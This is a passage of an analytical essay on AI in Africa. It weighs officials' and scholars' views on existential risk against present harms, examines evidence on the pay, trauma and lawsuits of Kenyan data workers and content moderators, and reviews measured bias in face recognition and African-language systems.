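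The African Union mentions existential risk in a recommendation about diplomacy, which calls for the AU Commission to lead Africa's participation in global debates about AI governance and "future planetary and existential risks of AI". The drafters do not define "existential", and the listed actions, such as training diplomats and creating a web portal for major events, could apply to almost any subject. But the recommendation makes it hard to argue that only Northern governments consider existential risk their concern.

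Two other proposals in the strategy could help guard against catastrophe, whether or not that was their purpose. One is an independent regional ethics board that would review applications from groups that want to build large new AI systems with significant effects on African societies. The other is African-led research on the short-, medium- and long-term risks of AI. The strategy also cites a 2021 resolution in which the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights called on states to keep AI under human control and said that this should become a human rights principle. The resolution concerns rights rather than superintelligence in particular, but it came two years before the Bletchley summit.

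Iluobe and Selvan conclude that structural concerns remain peripheral in the African Union's policy. That seems fair, since the strategy runs to more than sixty pages but has no dedicated programme for its recommendation on existential risk. The strategy does have a link to AI safety scholarship, as its acknowledgements name Rachel Adams, who later co-wrote the African safety agenda with Samuel Segun.

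### The fear of being left behind

Abiy Ahmed, the prime minister of Ethiopia, has come closest to ranking the dangers. Iluobe and Selvan begin their paper with his remark, from a headline of the Ethiopian state broadcaster, that "Our Slumber Worries Me More Than AI". The remark ranks inaction above AI as a worry, but it doesn't mention extinction, so it is weak evidence that he rejects that danger. Abiy has some standing to speak for the continent as the African Union's champion for AI and digital health, according to ENA's *Prime Minister Abiy Pledges Ethiopia’s Commitment to Sharing AI Experience Across Africa*. In May 2025, an African Union press release quoted him calling AI "the engine of transformation". He later told the organisation's 39th summit that Ethiopia was preparing to open an AI university, as ENA's *Ethiopia Sets Sight on AI Leadership in Africa* reports.

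Bosun Tijani, the Nigerian minister who attended the Bletchley summit, gave a similar warning at a technology fair in Abuja in September 2025. iAfrica quotes him as saying that "if we are not deliberate, AI will widen the global productivity gap". *Africa Must Adopt AI to Catch Up With Digital Devt* (allAfrica, 2025) has "delivering" in place of "deliberate". Ishaku, writing for the Nigerian government's information technology agency, adds that Tijani contrasted countries making rapid gains from AI with African economies that still depend on guesswork. Tijani called falling behind "the risk for Africa", but he did not compare it with extinction. His government also considers safety, and Nigeria's AI strategy contains a formal framework for assessing risks.

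Philip Thigo, Kenya's special envoy on technology, is harder to classify. He represented Kenya, the only African member, at the San Francisco launch of an international network of AI safety institutes, according to Kenya News Agency's *Ambassador Thigo Leads Kenya’s Participation in Historic AI Safety Network Launch*. He also wants faster investment. In allAfrica's *'Jobs Will Be Lost'* (2026), he urges Kenya to invest in talent and digital infrastructure while preparing workers for displacement. In TelecomTV's *Kenya’s tech envoy outlines AI strategy for developing nations*, an interview at a Huawei event, he says countries must invest in practical uses of AI to find out whether it creates jobs, what the risks are and what opportunities they are missing.

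Thigo worries more about people handing their thinking to AI than about missed opportunities. In Capital FM's *Government Warns Against ‘Outsourcing Our Brains’ to AI*, he says that "we are delegating our thinking to machines" and calls this "the number one risk". He lists exclusion, child safety and human agency as three areas that need attention. His main worry does not fit neatly into either side of the scholarly dispute, because a loss of independent thinking would be a present harm if it is already happening, and would also make human oversight of AI much weaker.

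The officials share some of the scholars' complaints. Thigo is concerned that countries may "export data and import finished intelligence", according to WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency. CIO Africa reports that Abiy has warned African leaders about digital exploitation and called for data sovereignty, meaning control over their countries' own data. In 2020, Birhane made a similar complaint about foreign ownership and profit.

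The disagreement is over what to do about it. The officials want Africa to adopt more AI, sooner, and to own more of it. Scholars who put present harms first want governments to find out whom a system might hurt before they let it spread. Governments would still need to do this for African-owned systems, because a lending app built in Nairobi could score borrowers by their phone data just as unfairly as one built in California. If a regulator wanted to delay such apps until somebody had audited them, the same ministries that talk about digital exploitation might well resist. Rapid adoption would also increase the deployment risks that Orembo describes, unless regulators' budgets grew with it.

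Tijani was speaking at a trade fair, and the TelecomTV interviewer asked Thigo how Huawei was contributing. Officials seeking investment have a reason to emphasise opportunity, so their statements on such occasions are good evidence of what they want from investors but much weaker evidence of what they privately fear.

### What researchers on the continent think

In *The stories shaping Africa's AI future* (Africa Is Country, 2026), Anye-Nkwenti Nyamnjoh of the University of Cape Town and Scott Timcke describe eight competing accounts of AI in Africa and argue that each directs attention to some problems and away from others.

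| Account | How it pictures Africa | What it tends to hide |
|---|---|---|
| African renaissance | Able to skip the traditional route through industry | Debt, dependence and unequal ownership |
| Vulnerability | Exposed to surveillance, bias and exclusion | Africans' own part in shaping technology |
| Anti-colonial | A source of data, minerals and cheap labour | Differences among Africans and their room to negotiate |
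| Sovereignty | States that should control infrastructure and rules | Continued reliance on foreign cloud services and models |
| Ubuntu | A source of moral ideas about community | Who controls capital and technical standards |
| Linguistic justice | Speakers whose languages AI handles badly | Ownership and power beyond language |
| Market pragmatism | A market that needs common rules | Labour, ownership and democratic control |
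| Frugal innovation | Inventive with cheap or offline tools | The need for public investment |

The present-harms-first critique draws mostly on the vulnerability and anti-colonial accounts. Ministers tend to combine the renaissance and sovereignty accounts, and Nyamnjoh and Timcke cite the African Union's strategy as an example of the renaissance account. Nyamnjoh and Timcke do not treat these combinations as accidental. Appeals to sovereignty can gain force from anti-colonial criticism, and market pragmatism depends on the optimism of the renaissance account.

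Existential risk is not among the eight accounts. Nyamnjoh and Timcke argue that institutions serve what the dominant accounts bring into view and ignore what they leave out. If so, institutions built on these eight would probably neglect extinction, which should worry anyone who thinks it likely. But the article maps arguments without measuring how many people hold each one. Its omission of extinction also doesn't prove that Nyamnjoh and Timcke reject the risk, because the safety agenda that Timcke co-wrote covers it.

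Other researchers set existential risk aside without denying it. In June 2025, the EthicsLab at the University of Cape Town, where Nyamnjoh works, held a webinar on AI safety with Segun as its speaker. The organisers described existential threats as a familiar concern and chose to ask whose safety is at stake in Africa. Someone could choose that focus for a webinar and still think extinction quite possible.

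An article from the Global Center on AI Governance, where Segun and Adams work, makes a more sceptical argument about artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, though it does not discuss extinction. According to the article, US President Harry Truman described much of the world as underdeveloped after the Second World War, which made Western industry the standard for everyone. The article argues that the race to build superintelligence continues this pattern, with Africans doing the tedious and badly paid parts of the work. It also argues that the standard of intelligence is Western. In Zambia, for example, people count social responsibility as part of being intelligent, so a machine that excelled at every Western test could still be unintelligent by that measure.

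All of this could be true without making such a machine any less dangerous. A system that plans and persuades better than any human but has no sense of responsibility towards others is very close to what safety researchers fear. In some ways, the Zambian definition describes the problem better than the one AI companies use. The article also contends that claims that human-level AI is close reflect technology leaders' financial interests and lack rigorous evidence. As with the other conflicts of interest in this dispute, that does not show that the claims are false.

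The same centre, the Global Center on AI Governance, has also published a more open view. Its event announcement *How Should Africa Respond to the Growing Power of Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* (2025) notes that experts disagree about whether AI could override human control, and quotes Geoffrey Hinton's estimate that the risk is between 1% and 99%. That range is too wide to show how likely the organisers think the risk is. But they conclude that Africa should help shape the debate, which suggests that they don't dismiss the danger.

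Commentators outside universities also disagree. An opinion article on the website of AfriLabs, a network of African innovation hubs, compares fear of AI with earlier fears that technology would end the world, and argues that "the human behind the operation has always been the real threat". *What the call to ban AI super intelligence means for Zim, Africa*, an article in the Zimbabwean newspaper The Herald, is more sympathetic to people who fear superintelligence. It draws a moral lesson for African industry from the proposed ban and calls for the continent to put human welfare ahead of computing power.

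None of these works reports how many Africa-based researchers reject existential risk outright, but few of the prominent ones seem to. Orembo, Atuire, Segun and the ILINA researchers in Nairobi all take catastrophic AI risk seriously. The bluntest dismissals have come from outside Africa, including the *Noema* article, most of whose authors work in Montreal.

Published work probably understates how common it is to dismiss existential risk from AI. A computer scientist in Dakar who thinks the subject is silly has little reason to write a paper about it, and a survey of English-language articles would miss one written in French. Funding may also influence what gets published. Canadian and British public money paid for both the sceptical article on superintelligence and the African safety agenda, so the funders evidently did not require one conclusion, but they help decide which African debates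 about AI get an audience.

### What the public thinks

Scholars and ministers are a tiny and unusual minority of Africa's roughly 1.5 billion people. Finding out whether existential risk worries other Africans would require a representative survey with a carefully worded question.

In *Could AI threaten humanity?* (Adoyi, 2026), the Nigerian technology site TechCabal informally asked eight Africans whether they thought AI might one day threaten humanity, "potentially even to the point of killing us all". Because the question was about possibility, someone who thought the chance was one in a million could truthfully say yes. The question also combined two ideas, since a person might see AI as a threat to humanity because of unemployment or war without expecting everyone to die. Respondents did not have to compare the threat with other dangers, so someone could answer yes and still want the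 government to deal with biased software first.

Eight people chosen by a journalist cannot represent Africa. The interviews are more useful as a sign that, in September 2026, an African publication considered human extinction a reasonable subject for its own readers, not just a concern for people elsewhere.

Before a town hall meeting on AI in Africa, organisers asked people whether they saw the technology as friend or foe. The United Nations' *Africa and Artificial Intelligence* describes three recorded answers that the audience heard. One person called AI a tool that could do harm in the wrong hands, and was most worried about whether African leaders were ready to use it for good. The others raised jobs and whether regulators could make AI respect African values and culture. Three selected recordings are even weaker evidence than eight interviews, but the first answer is interesting because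 the speaker was most worried about leaders at home, while many critics of AI in Africa concentrate on companies in California.

Large international polls often ask whether AI makes people excited or nervous, or whether it will mostly help or mostly harm. These questions can't settle the dispute over priorities, because someone afraid of losing a call-centre job and someone afraid of extinction would give the same answer. A better survey would describe several dangers, including unfair loan decisions, mass unemployment, foreign control of data and an AI system that escapes human control. It would then ask how likely people think each one is and which their government should spend money on first. The two answers might well differ, since a trader in Kano could think a catastrophe fairly likely and still put unemployment first because she doubts her government could do anything about the catastrophe.

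## Evidence on the exploitation of data workers

Critics of the AI industry cite the treatment of Kenyan data workers more often than almost any other present harm. The evidence includes payslips, contracts, psychiatric reports and court files, but most of it concerns a few employers in Nairobi and comes from people in dispute with them. There is little doubt that some workers were seriously harmed, but it is much less clear how many.

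### What data workers do

The best-known case began with a fault in GPT-3, the language model that preceded ChatGPT. OpenAI had trained it on hundreds of billions of words from the internet, and it sometimes produced violent, sexist or racist text. Hundreds of people would have needed decades to clean that much material by hand. OpenAI therefore had a small group teach a second AI system to recognise it, as Perrigo (2023) reported in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, an investigation for *TIME*:

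1. From November 2021, OpenAI sent tens of thousands of passages to an outsourcing firm in Kenya. Some described child sexual abuse, torture or suicide in detail.
2. Workers read each passage and labelled what it contained, such as sexual violence or hate speech.
3. Engineers trained a detector on the labelled examples so that it could recognise similar text by itself.
4. OpenAI built the detector into ChatGPT to stop toxic replies before users saw them. It could also remove toxic text from the training data of later models.

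Other data workers mark pedestrians in images for self-driving cars, or compare a chatbot's answers so that developers can train it to give answers people prefer. AFP (2025) cites a consultancy's estimate that data labelling was a $3.8 billion market in 2024 and would exceed $17 billion within five years.

Content moderators do similar work for social media platforms. They read or watch each reported post, look for violations, make a decision and apply a label. At Meta's contractor in Nairobi, the time allowed for each post fell from 70 seconds to 50, according to court files that Odongo (2026) describes in *The human cost of keeping social media clean*. Companies also use moderators' decisions to train AI systems that filter posts automatically.

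### How the contracts run

The people who read OpenAI's passages worked for Sama, a San Francisco company that employs people in Kenya, Uganda and India and markets itself as an "ethical AI" firm. OpenAI signed three contracts with Sama, worth about $200,000 in total, and Sama hired about three dozen workers for the project. OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 for each hour of work, and the workers took home between $1.32 and $2 of it.

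Sama told Perrigo that the $12.50 also paid for infrastructure, benefits and supervisors, so the difference was not all profit. But the arrangement made it unclear who was responsible for the workers. OpenAI said that Sama managed their pay and mental health care, and that OpenAI had understood they could refuse any task without penalty.

*Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues, 2025) found 17 major outsourcing firms operating in 43 of Africa's 55 countries, mostly for clients in North America and Europe. Three of its authors work in Switzerland, and the other five are officers of the African Content Moderators Union. *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026), from the German development agency GIZ, describes subcontracting structures in Africa and Asia that are "designed to externalise risk" and leave many workers without written terms or the protection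 of national labour law.

Some data workers have no office or manager and find their tasks on websites. An Egyptian worker quoted in *Data Work in Egypt* (2026) said that payment passed from one platform to a second, which held it for 39 days before sending it to PayPal. The worker then received it on a card only at the start of the next month. Workers can also lose this kind of work suddenly. Remotasks, owned by the American company Scale AI, shut down thousands of accounts in African countries in March 2024, according to the Data Workers' Inquiry, a collection of studies written by workers.

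### Pay, local wages and living costs

Perrigo reviewed hundreds of pages of internal documents, including payslips, so his pay figures are more reliable than those based on memory. The most junior labellers, who made up most of the teams, earned a basic salary of $170 a month and a bonus of about $70 for handling explicit material. Sama gave him a higher pay range for the project but would not say which jobs paid the most. The table compares both sets of figures with the pay of Egyptian platform workers and Facebook moderators. The moderators' pay comes from court papers cited in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* (Muthoni, 2026).

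| Workers | Reported pay | Comparison in the same source |
|---|---|---|
| Junior labellers on OpenAI's project, from Perrigo | $1.32 to $1.44 an hour after tax | $1.52 an hour, the minimum wage for a Nairobi receptionist |
| Workers on the same project, by Sama's account | $1.46 to $3.74 an hour after tax | As above |
| Facebook moderators in Nairobi, from Muthoni | About $2.20 an hour | $18 to $20 an hour for moderators in other countries |
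| Platform workers in Egypt, from *Data Work in Egypt* | For many, less than $10 over three months | Below what a person needs to live on |

The receptionist's wage is probably before tax, so the gap between it and the labellers' take-home pay is smaller than it looks. Still, a company that pays close to the legal minimum for office work has little reason to boast about its wages. Facebook says it requires its contractors to provide "industry-leading pay, benefits and support". Sama claims to have helped lift more than 50,000 people out of poverty, and its late founder, Leila Janah, defended paying at local levels, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

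Pidoux and colleagues report that the workers they surveyed earned less than their national averages. Official wage averages usually cover formal jobs, and many Africans earn less than that in informal ones. This makes the finding less damning, since a labeller paid below the average can still earn more than someone in informal work. But many data workers are graduates, including all five union officers who co-wrote the paper, and they might reasonably have expected something better.

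Some evidence from the workers supports the firms' defence that these are worthwhile formal jobs. When Sama ended the OpenAI project early, managers told staff that they no longer wanted to expose them to such content. One worker recalled that the staff replied that "it was a way to provide for our families". Most of the team moved to lower-paid tasks without the bonus, and others lost their jobs. Pidoux and colleagues also say that data workers object to the conditions rather than the work. The jobs were therefore probably better than the alternatives, but people with few alternatives will accept very bad terms.

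None of these comparisons measures pay against a household budget. The junior labellers' $240 a month would give a family of four roughly $2 per person per day, which would have to cover rent in Nairobi as well as food. A young person living with working parents would be much better off on the same wage.

What the client could have afforded is a better benchmark for labellers' pay than what moderators earn in richer countries, where prices are higher. Doubling the basic pay and bonus of three dozen junior labellers would have cost roughly $100,000 a year. In January 2023, the client, OpenAI, was reportedly in talks with investors at a valuation of $29 billion.

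### Psychological harm and the counselling defence

All four Sama employees Perrigo interviewed said the work had mentally scarred them. One had recurring visions after reading a description of sexual abuse. Three said managers expected them to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, while Sama put the figure at 70. A worker would have just over two minutes per passage at 250, and nearly eight at 70. The documents and payslips make the account of pay better supported than any estimate of trauma based on four anonymous interviews.

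The medical evidence from Facebook's moderators is much stronger. Ian Kanyanya, head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital in Nairobi, diagnosed more than 140 of them with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and other conditions. *Facebook inflicted 'lifelong trauma' on Kenyan content moderators, campaigners say* (Stockwell, 2024) reports that the moderators' lawyers filed his reports in court on 4 December 2024. Odongo reports that 81% of the people Kanyanya assessed had severe or extremely severe PTSD, and that at least 40 were misusing alcohol, drugs or medicines. Kanyanya examined them about a year after they had stopped moderating, and concluded that the work was the main cause of their conditions.

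The 81% figure is not an estimate of how many moderators develop severe PTSD. The moderators examined were suing their former employer, and someone who felt fine had less reason to join the suit. Losing a job, and in some cases a work permit, may also have made their symptoms worse. Nobody had examined them before they started the job, and the reports have no comparison group.

But selection bias is less of a problem here than in most lawsuits. Meta's decision to close the Nairobi hub in 2023 eliminated just over 200 jobs, and 183 moderators sued, a number equal to most of the final workforce. If 81% of 140 people had severe PTSD, there were more than 110 severe cases. More than 200 people must have worked there over the years, but that many cases would be alarming even in a workplace several times that size.

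A survey from outside Kenya suggests that such severe harm is not universal. *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* (Spence and DeMarco, 2025) anonymously surveyed a large sample of moderators at one international company online. Just over a quarter, still a substantial share, had moderate to severe psychological distress. The two figures are not directly comparable, because distress is a broader condition than PTSD and these moderators still had their jobs.

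The companies' main defence is that they provide counselling. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2025) reports that Meta says it requires contractors to offer on-site support from trained practitioners around the clock. Sama told Perrigo that workers could see licensed therapists individually at any time. The four workers said sessions were rare because managers wanted higher output, and two said they had been offered only group sessions.

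Even if the companies offered the support they say they did, it may not have helped much. *When Testing AI Tests Us* describes research in which moderators who talked to colleagues, or who had mental health services available, were less distressed, but those who used the services were not. The most distressed people are the most likely to seek counselling, so this does not prove that counselling fails. Still, companies cannot show they protected workers just by showing that they offered therapy. Odongo adds that confidentiality agreements left some moderators unable to tell a therapist what was causing their symptoms.

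### Interviews, workers' research and the missing survey

Equidem, a labour rights organisation, interviewed 113 data workers, including 42 who worked for Meta's contractors, in Colombia, Kenya and the Philippines between August and October 2024. One summary of the findings also lists Ghana. Equidem's *Scroll. Click. Suffer* (2025) reports PTSD, drug dependency, exploitative contracts and punishment for speaking out. OpenAI replied that it had investigated and found no evidence for the claims. The interviews are most useful for their geographic range, because one bad manager is unlikely to explain similar complaints on different continents, but they cannot show how many other workers had different experiences.

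In the Data Workers' Inquiry, workers both chose the questions and answered them. Botlhokwa Ranta made a zine about the women, mothers and migrants who moderated content at Sama, and Fasica Berhane Gebrekidan wrote about drug dependency among moderators in Nairobi. Kauna Ibrahim Malgwi, a former moderator and a clinical psychologist, designed a mental health programme for data workers. People who have done the job know what to ask, and colleagues may tell them things they would hide from a visiting academic. But researchers who begin with a problem they have experienced are likely to find others who share it.

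Two recent surveys are larger but have similar limits. Pidoux and colleagues received 81 questionnaires, mostly from former workers, and found short contracts, routine overwork and psychological stress. Wilson, Mair and colleagues (2026), in *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI*, surveyed 134 data workers in Kenya and reported low pay and a lack of compensation for exposure to graphic material. They recruited respondents through a workers' collective, whose members may well have more grievances than other workers. Mophat Okinyi, a former Sama labeller, co-wrote both papers and wrote the Inquiry's study of Remotasks, so the three sources are not fully independent.

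Fairwork, a research project based at Oxford, scores outsourcing firms against a fixed set of principles. It had earlier found "a broader culture of fear" at Sama. Fairwork (2025) lists changes the company had since made, which suggests that scrutiny can improve conditions.

No published survey of African data workers seems to be representative, so nobody can say whether the typical worker is traumatised, merely underpaid or fairly satisfied. Researchers would need to draw a random sample from a list of all the workers, including those who are content and still employed. Outsourcing firms have such lists for their own staff but treat much of their business as confidential. A labour ministry could require them to cooperate, and researchers would learn more from the resulting survey than from another hundred interviews with volunteers.

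### The Kenyan lawsuits and the workers' unions

Former moderators have been suing Meta in Kenya since 2022. The table covers their cases, a related case about hate speech in Ethiopia, and a new suit over AI training. The table's sources are a timeline by Toussaint Nothias of New York University and later news reports.

| Who is suing | Filed | Main allegations | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|---|
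| Daniel Motaung, a South African former moderator | May 2022 | Human trafficking, union-busting, poor mental health support | Ruling postponed in February 2026 |
| 183 moderators, later 185 | March 2023 | Unfair dismissal, discriminatory hiring, unequal pay | Ruling postponed in February 2026 |
| Two Ethiopians and Kenya's Katiba Institute | December 2022 | Facebook amplified hatred during the Tigray war | Hearing on new evidence listed for 12 November 2026 |
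| 30 former Sama workers | Reported in August 2026 | Forced labour, sexual and violent content, unlawful secrecy agreements | Before the labour court |

Meta first argued that it could not be sued in Kenya because it was not registered there and did not employ the moderators. Kenyan judges repeatedly disagreed. In 2023, one held that Meta was the moderators' "true employer", partly because they worked on its software, and the court ordered that they receive medical and psychiatric care. Mediation later that year failed. Meta lost its appeal in September 2024, as Musambi (2024) reported in *Appellate court rules that Meta can be sued in Kenya*.

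These rulings matter well beyond Kenya because they weaken the protection a client gets from hiring through a contractor, but they concern only which court can hear the cases and who can be a defendant. After more than four years, no Kenyan court has decided whether Meta or Sama unlawfully harmed the moderators, and both companies deny it. Capital News' *Court postpones ruling in two cases against Meta* (2026) reports the most recent delay in the two moderators' cases. In the United States, by contrast, Facebook settled with moderators in 2020, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *'They should care about us'*.

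The 2026 suit concerns AI more directly. Sama stopped moderating content in 2023 but continued to label data for Meta, including footage from the company's Ray-Ban smart glasses. One worker says in court papers that everything he saw on his first day was sexual, which his job description had not mentioned. After details of the project leaked, Sama warned staff about confidentiality. Meta's contract ended, and Sama announced it would lay off more than a thousand people, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). The 30 claimants want 3.6 billion shillings, or about $28 million.

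Data workers have also organised outside the courts. In May 2023, more than 150 moderators who worked for Meta, ByteDance and OpenAI through contractors formed Africa's first content moderators' union. In 2026, a Kenyan court gave outsourced workers in general the right to join unions and benefit from collective agreements (Omelo and Nyarianya, *COTU hails landmark court ruling protecting outsourced workers*). In November, the campaign group The Oversight Lab demanded compensation and stricter regulation of outsourcing (Ngugi, 2026, *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health*).

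The unions' greatest weakness is that a client can move its contract elsewhere, which also gives Kenya's government a reason to avoid confronting Meta. In *Meta Returns to Kenya’s High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*, Gathimba (2026) argues that the government wants outsourcing jobs so much that it has in effect taken the company's side.

### How much of the harm belongs to AI

Much of the insecurity would exist without AI. In Madagascar, data workers earn about as much as other workers in the local outsourcing industry, according to *Where does AI come from* (2025). Those other workers, some of whom enter data for online shops or transcribe newspapers, also have short contracts and late payments. The problem is not limited to poor countries. In Barcelona, the Canadian firm Telus laid off 2,062 people who had moderated content for Meta. More than half had begun legal action over alleged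 pay discrimination based on language and origin, and a union is now suing over what it calls retaliation, according to The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026).

Facebook users posted most of the traumatic material described in the medical reports, and social media companies needed people to review such posts long before ChatGPT existed. The OpenAI project is a much clearer case of harm from AI, because nobody would have needed those labels otherwise, but the evidence of trauma there comes from four people. The best medical evidence is therefore mostly about social media, and critics should be careful about presenting it as evidence about AI in general.

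They reply that a company is responsible for a supply chain it chose, just as a clothing brand is responsible for its factories. This is a strong argument for holding AI companies liable. It also suggests that the most useful remedies are in labour law, such as limits on exposure to graphic material and joint liability for clients and contractors. These would protect call-centre workers and Facebook moderators as well as people who train chatbots.

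### The labour behind "safe" models

Critics often point out that some of these workers were hurt by work meant to make AI safe. An OpenAI spokesperson called classifying harmful material "a necessary step" in reducing the amount of violent and sexual content in training data. A few dozen workers read descriptions of abuse so that millions of users would not have to, but OpenAI's idea of safety included too little protection for those workers.

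This irony is awkward for both sides of the dispute over existential risk. The safety work at Sama was meant to keep hate speech and sexual violence out of a chatbot's replies, not to prevent extinction. People who put present harms first usually demand this kind of protection. One petitioner in the Ethiopian case is the son of Meareg Amare, a chemistry professor whom gunmen murdered in 2021 after Facebook posts singled him out as Tigrayan. The petitioners want Meta to hire enough moderators who understand the region's languages and politics. If they win, more East Africans will spend their days looking at the kind of material that Kanyanya's patients say made them ill, and Meta will have to give them shorter shifts and better care than the Nairobi moderators say they received.

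## Evidence on bias and data extraction

Payslips and psychiatric reports document what happened to some of Nairobi's data workers. Bias and data extraction leave fewer records, and the people affected may never find out. Researchers have measured how often some AI systems make mistakes with African faces and languages, and Kenyan courts have examined two large attempts to obtain Kenyans' data. But much of what critics say about the resulting damage is still prediction.

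### How gaps in the data become errors

Training adjusts a machine learning system to make its average error across a set of examples as small as possible. If 95 of every 100 faces in those examples are light-skinned, cutting the error rate on those faces by one percentage point improves the average 19 times as much as the same cut on the darker ones. The examples also show less of how darker faces vary with age, hair and lighting, so the system may come to rely on features that work only for lighter faces.

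A badly chosen test can hide a system's high error rate on darker faces. Suppose a system gets 1% of lighter faces wrong and 35% of darker ones. If the test, like the training data, has 95% lighter faces and 5% darker ones, the overall error rate is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 35% = 2.7%, and the company can advertise an accuracy above 97%. On a test with equal numbers of lighter and darker faces, the error rate would be 18%. In Dakar, where nearly every customer has dark skin, it would be close to 35%.

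Those figures are invented, but they resemble the findings of *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which tested three commercial programs that guess whether a face is a man's or a woman's. Joy Buolamwini, whose parents are Ghanaian, worked at MIT. Timnit Gebru was then at Microsoft, which made one of the programs. Existing collections of test faces were mostly light-skinned (79.6% of the people in one, 86.2% in another), so Buolamwini and Gebru built their own from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament. According to the MIT Media Lab's summary of the project, also titled *Gender Shades*, they chose the three African countries (Rwanda, Senegal and South Africa) and three European countries (Iceland, Finland and Sweden) with the best balance of men and women in parliament. A dermatologist graded each person's skin on a six-point scale, and Buolamwini and Gebru counted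 the top three grades as lighter and the bottom three as darker.

| Error rate in 2017 | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Darker women, South Africa only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 23.8% |
| Face++ (China) | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 36.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 33.1% |

The most often quoted figures are the worst error rates for darker-skinned women, 34.7%, and for lighter-skinned men, 0.8%. The sample included about 270 darker-skinned women, so chance could shift the first figure by roughly six points either way, far too little to explain the gap. Picture quality doesn't explain it either. The European portraits were generally sharper than the African ones, but South Africa's were comparable to Europe's and showed the same pattern. On the South African portraits, Microsoft's program made mistakes only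 with darker-skinned women.

The cause of the gap is less certain. None of the companies disclosed its training data, so Buolamwini and Gebru could not check whether too few dark-skinned women appeared in it. Face++ did slightly better on darker men than on lighter men, which suggests that skin colour alone was not responsible. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that the training data may also have included too few of the face shapes or gender presentations common among darker-skinned people. Earlier research they cite found that face recognition systems from Western countries tended to do better on Western faces and Asian systems on Asian ones, which fits an explanation based on training data.

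The *Gender Shades* results are dated, since they describe products on sale in the spring of 2017. They also measure how well software guesses someone's gender, which is a different task from identifying a person, as police cameras do. Buolamwini and Gebru cite a 2012 study in which face recognition systems used by American police were less accurate for Black people, women and people aged 18 to 30. But we can't infer from either study how often a camera in Kampala picks out the wrong person today. Somebody would have to test that system on Ugandan faces, under the lighting conditions of Ugandan streets, and publish the results.

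Bias also has a different effect in a country where almost everyone belongs to the group the software handles badly. In the United States, an error rate that rises with darker skin puts some citizens at a disadvantage to others. In Senegal, it gives nearly everyone a worse product than Swedes get for the same price. Laws against discrimination between citizens may not cover this harm, although consumer protection law might.

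### African languages in speech and medicine

Language systems have the same difficulty, because most African languages have far less digital text and recorded speech than English. The usual measure for speech recognition is the word error rate:

Word error rate = (words wrongly replaced + words left out + words wrongly added) ÷ words actually spoken

If a nurse says "do not take two tablets" and the software leaves out "not", it gets one word in five wrong, an error rate of 20%. Mishearing "tablets" as "tablet" would give the same rate, though only the first mistake could poison somebody. Researchers often count wrong letters instead in languages such as isiXhosa, which pack a lot of meaning into long words, because one wrong letter would otherwise make the whole word count as an error. Established speech models had high and erratic letter error rates when tested on isiXhosa medical consultations.

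Results for medical translation are mixed. When South African researchers refined a system for translating information about medicines, its critical errors fell by more than 40% in isiZulu and siSwati but rose about tenfold in isiXhosa. The tenfold rise may be less alarming than it sounds, because a ratio doesn't show how common the errors were to begin with. Even so, developers can't assume that a system tested in one South African language will behave the same way in closely related ones. More data seems to help. By May 2026, a specialised translation model trained on scientific texts in African languages nearly matched two leading commercial models on single sentences, though newer commercial models were better at whole documents.

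The UN panel found "antibiotics" translated as "insecticides", and Orembo says it also found translations that confused categories of disease. A likely explanation for the antibiotics mistake is that the model had seen few medical texts in the language, and had learned that the word refers to something that kills small organisms but not which kind. The example does not show how often systems make this mistake, or that any patient has taken the wrong substance as a result.

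The panel also reports evidence that medical AI can help African patients. According to its *Preliminary Report* (2026), health workers in Rwanda responded positively to a clinical support tool that translated into and out of Kinyarwanda, and later studies in Kenya found that similar tools improved outcomes. The Kenyan tools worked in English, though, so those studies don't show whether patients would do as well with tools in Kikuyu or Dholuo. The panel adds that clinically validated tools can fail when their makers ignore local infrastructure and social conditions. Orembo describes this deployment risk, and better translation would remove only part of it.

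### Lending apps and police cameras

To show that biased software has harmed people in an African country, researchers need to trace its decisions to the people they affected, because a high error rate alone does not establish harm. There is much less evidence of this kind than there is on error rates.

Orembo lists credit scoring among her examples of harm but doesn't name a lender or describe a borrower. Jecker and colleagues cite a review by Hagerty and Rubinov, who say the risk of discriminatory results is particularly high outside the United States and Western Europe, especially when poorer countries import software from richer ones. This is a reasonable expectation given how the errors arise, but it doesn't show how many people have been refused loans.

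Unfair lending is also hard to measure. A lender finds out whether people repay only if it lends to them. If its software rejects 40% of market traders because they have no payslips, nobody can observe how many would have repaid. A regulator could require lenders to approve a small random sample of the applicants their software had rejected, and then compare repayment rates. It would also need to compare the software with the alternative, which for a trader without a bank account may have been no chance of a formal loan. An app that wrongly rejects many traders could still lend to more of them than the banks did.

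Segun and colleagues cite a 2020 figure from Ugandan police, who said facial recognition cameras had helped them track down and arrest more than 836 suspects. The police had an interest in showing that the cameras worked, and the figure does not distinguish between protesters, ordinary criminals and people who were wrongly identified. For Zimbabwe, Segun and colleagues report only that activists fear the authorities will use new cameras in the city of Bulawayo for surveillance.

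Even fairly accurate cameras could produce many false alarms. Suppose they scan 100,000 innocent people in a day, wrongly match 0.1% of them to a list of suspects, and correctly spot ten people who are on the list. The police would get 100 false alerts and ten correct ones, so more than nine in ten alerts would be wrong. If the false match rate were ten times higher for faces in that city, there would be 1,000 false alerts. The harm would depend on whether officers checked each match before making an arrest.

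Fewer face recognition errors would not help protesters whom the police were actually looking for, and those protesters might even benefit from being missing from the training data. Critics who ask for more African faces in the datasets should say what they want the systems to be used for.

### The Worldcoin scans

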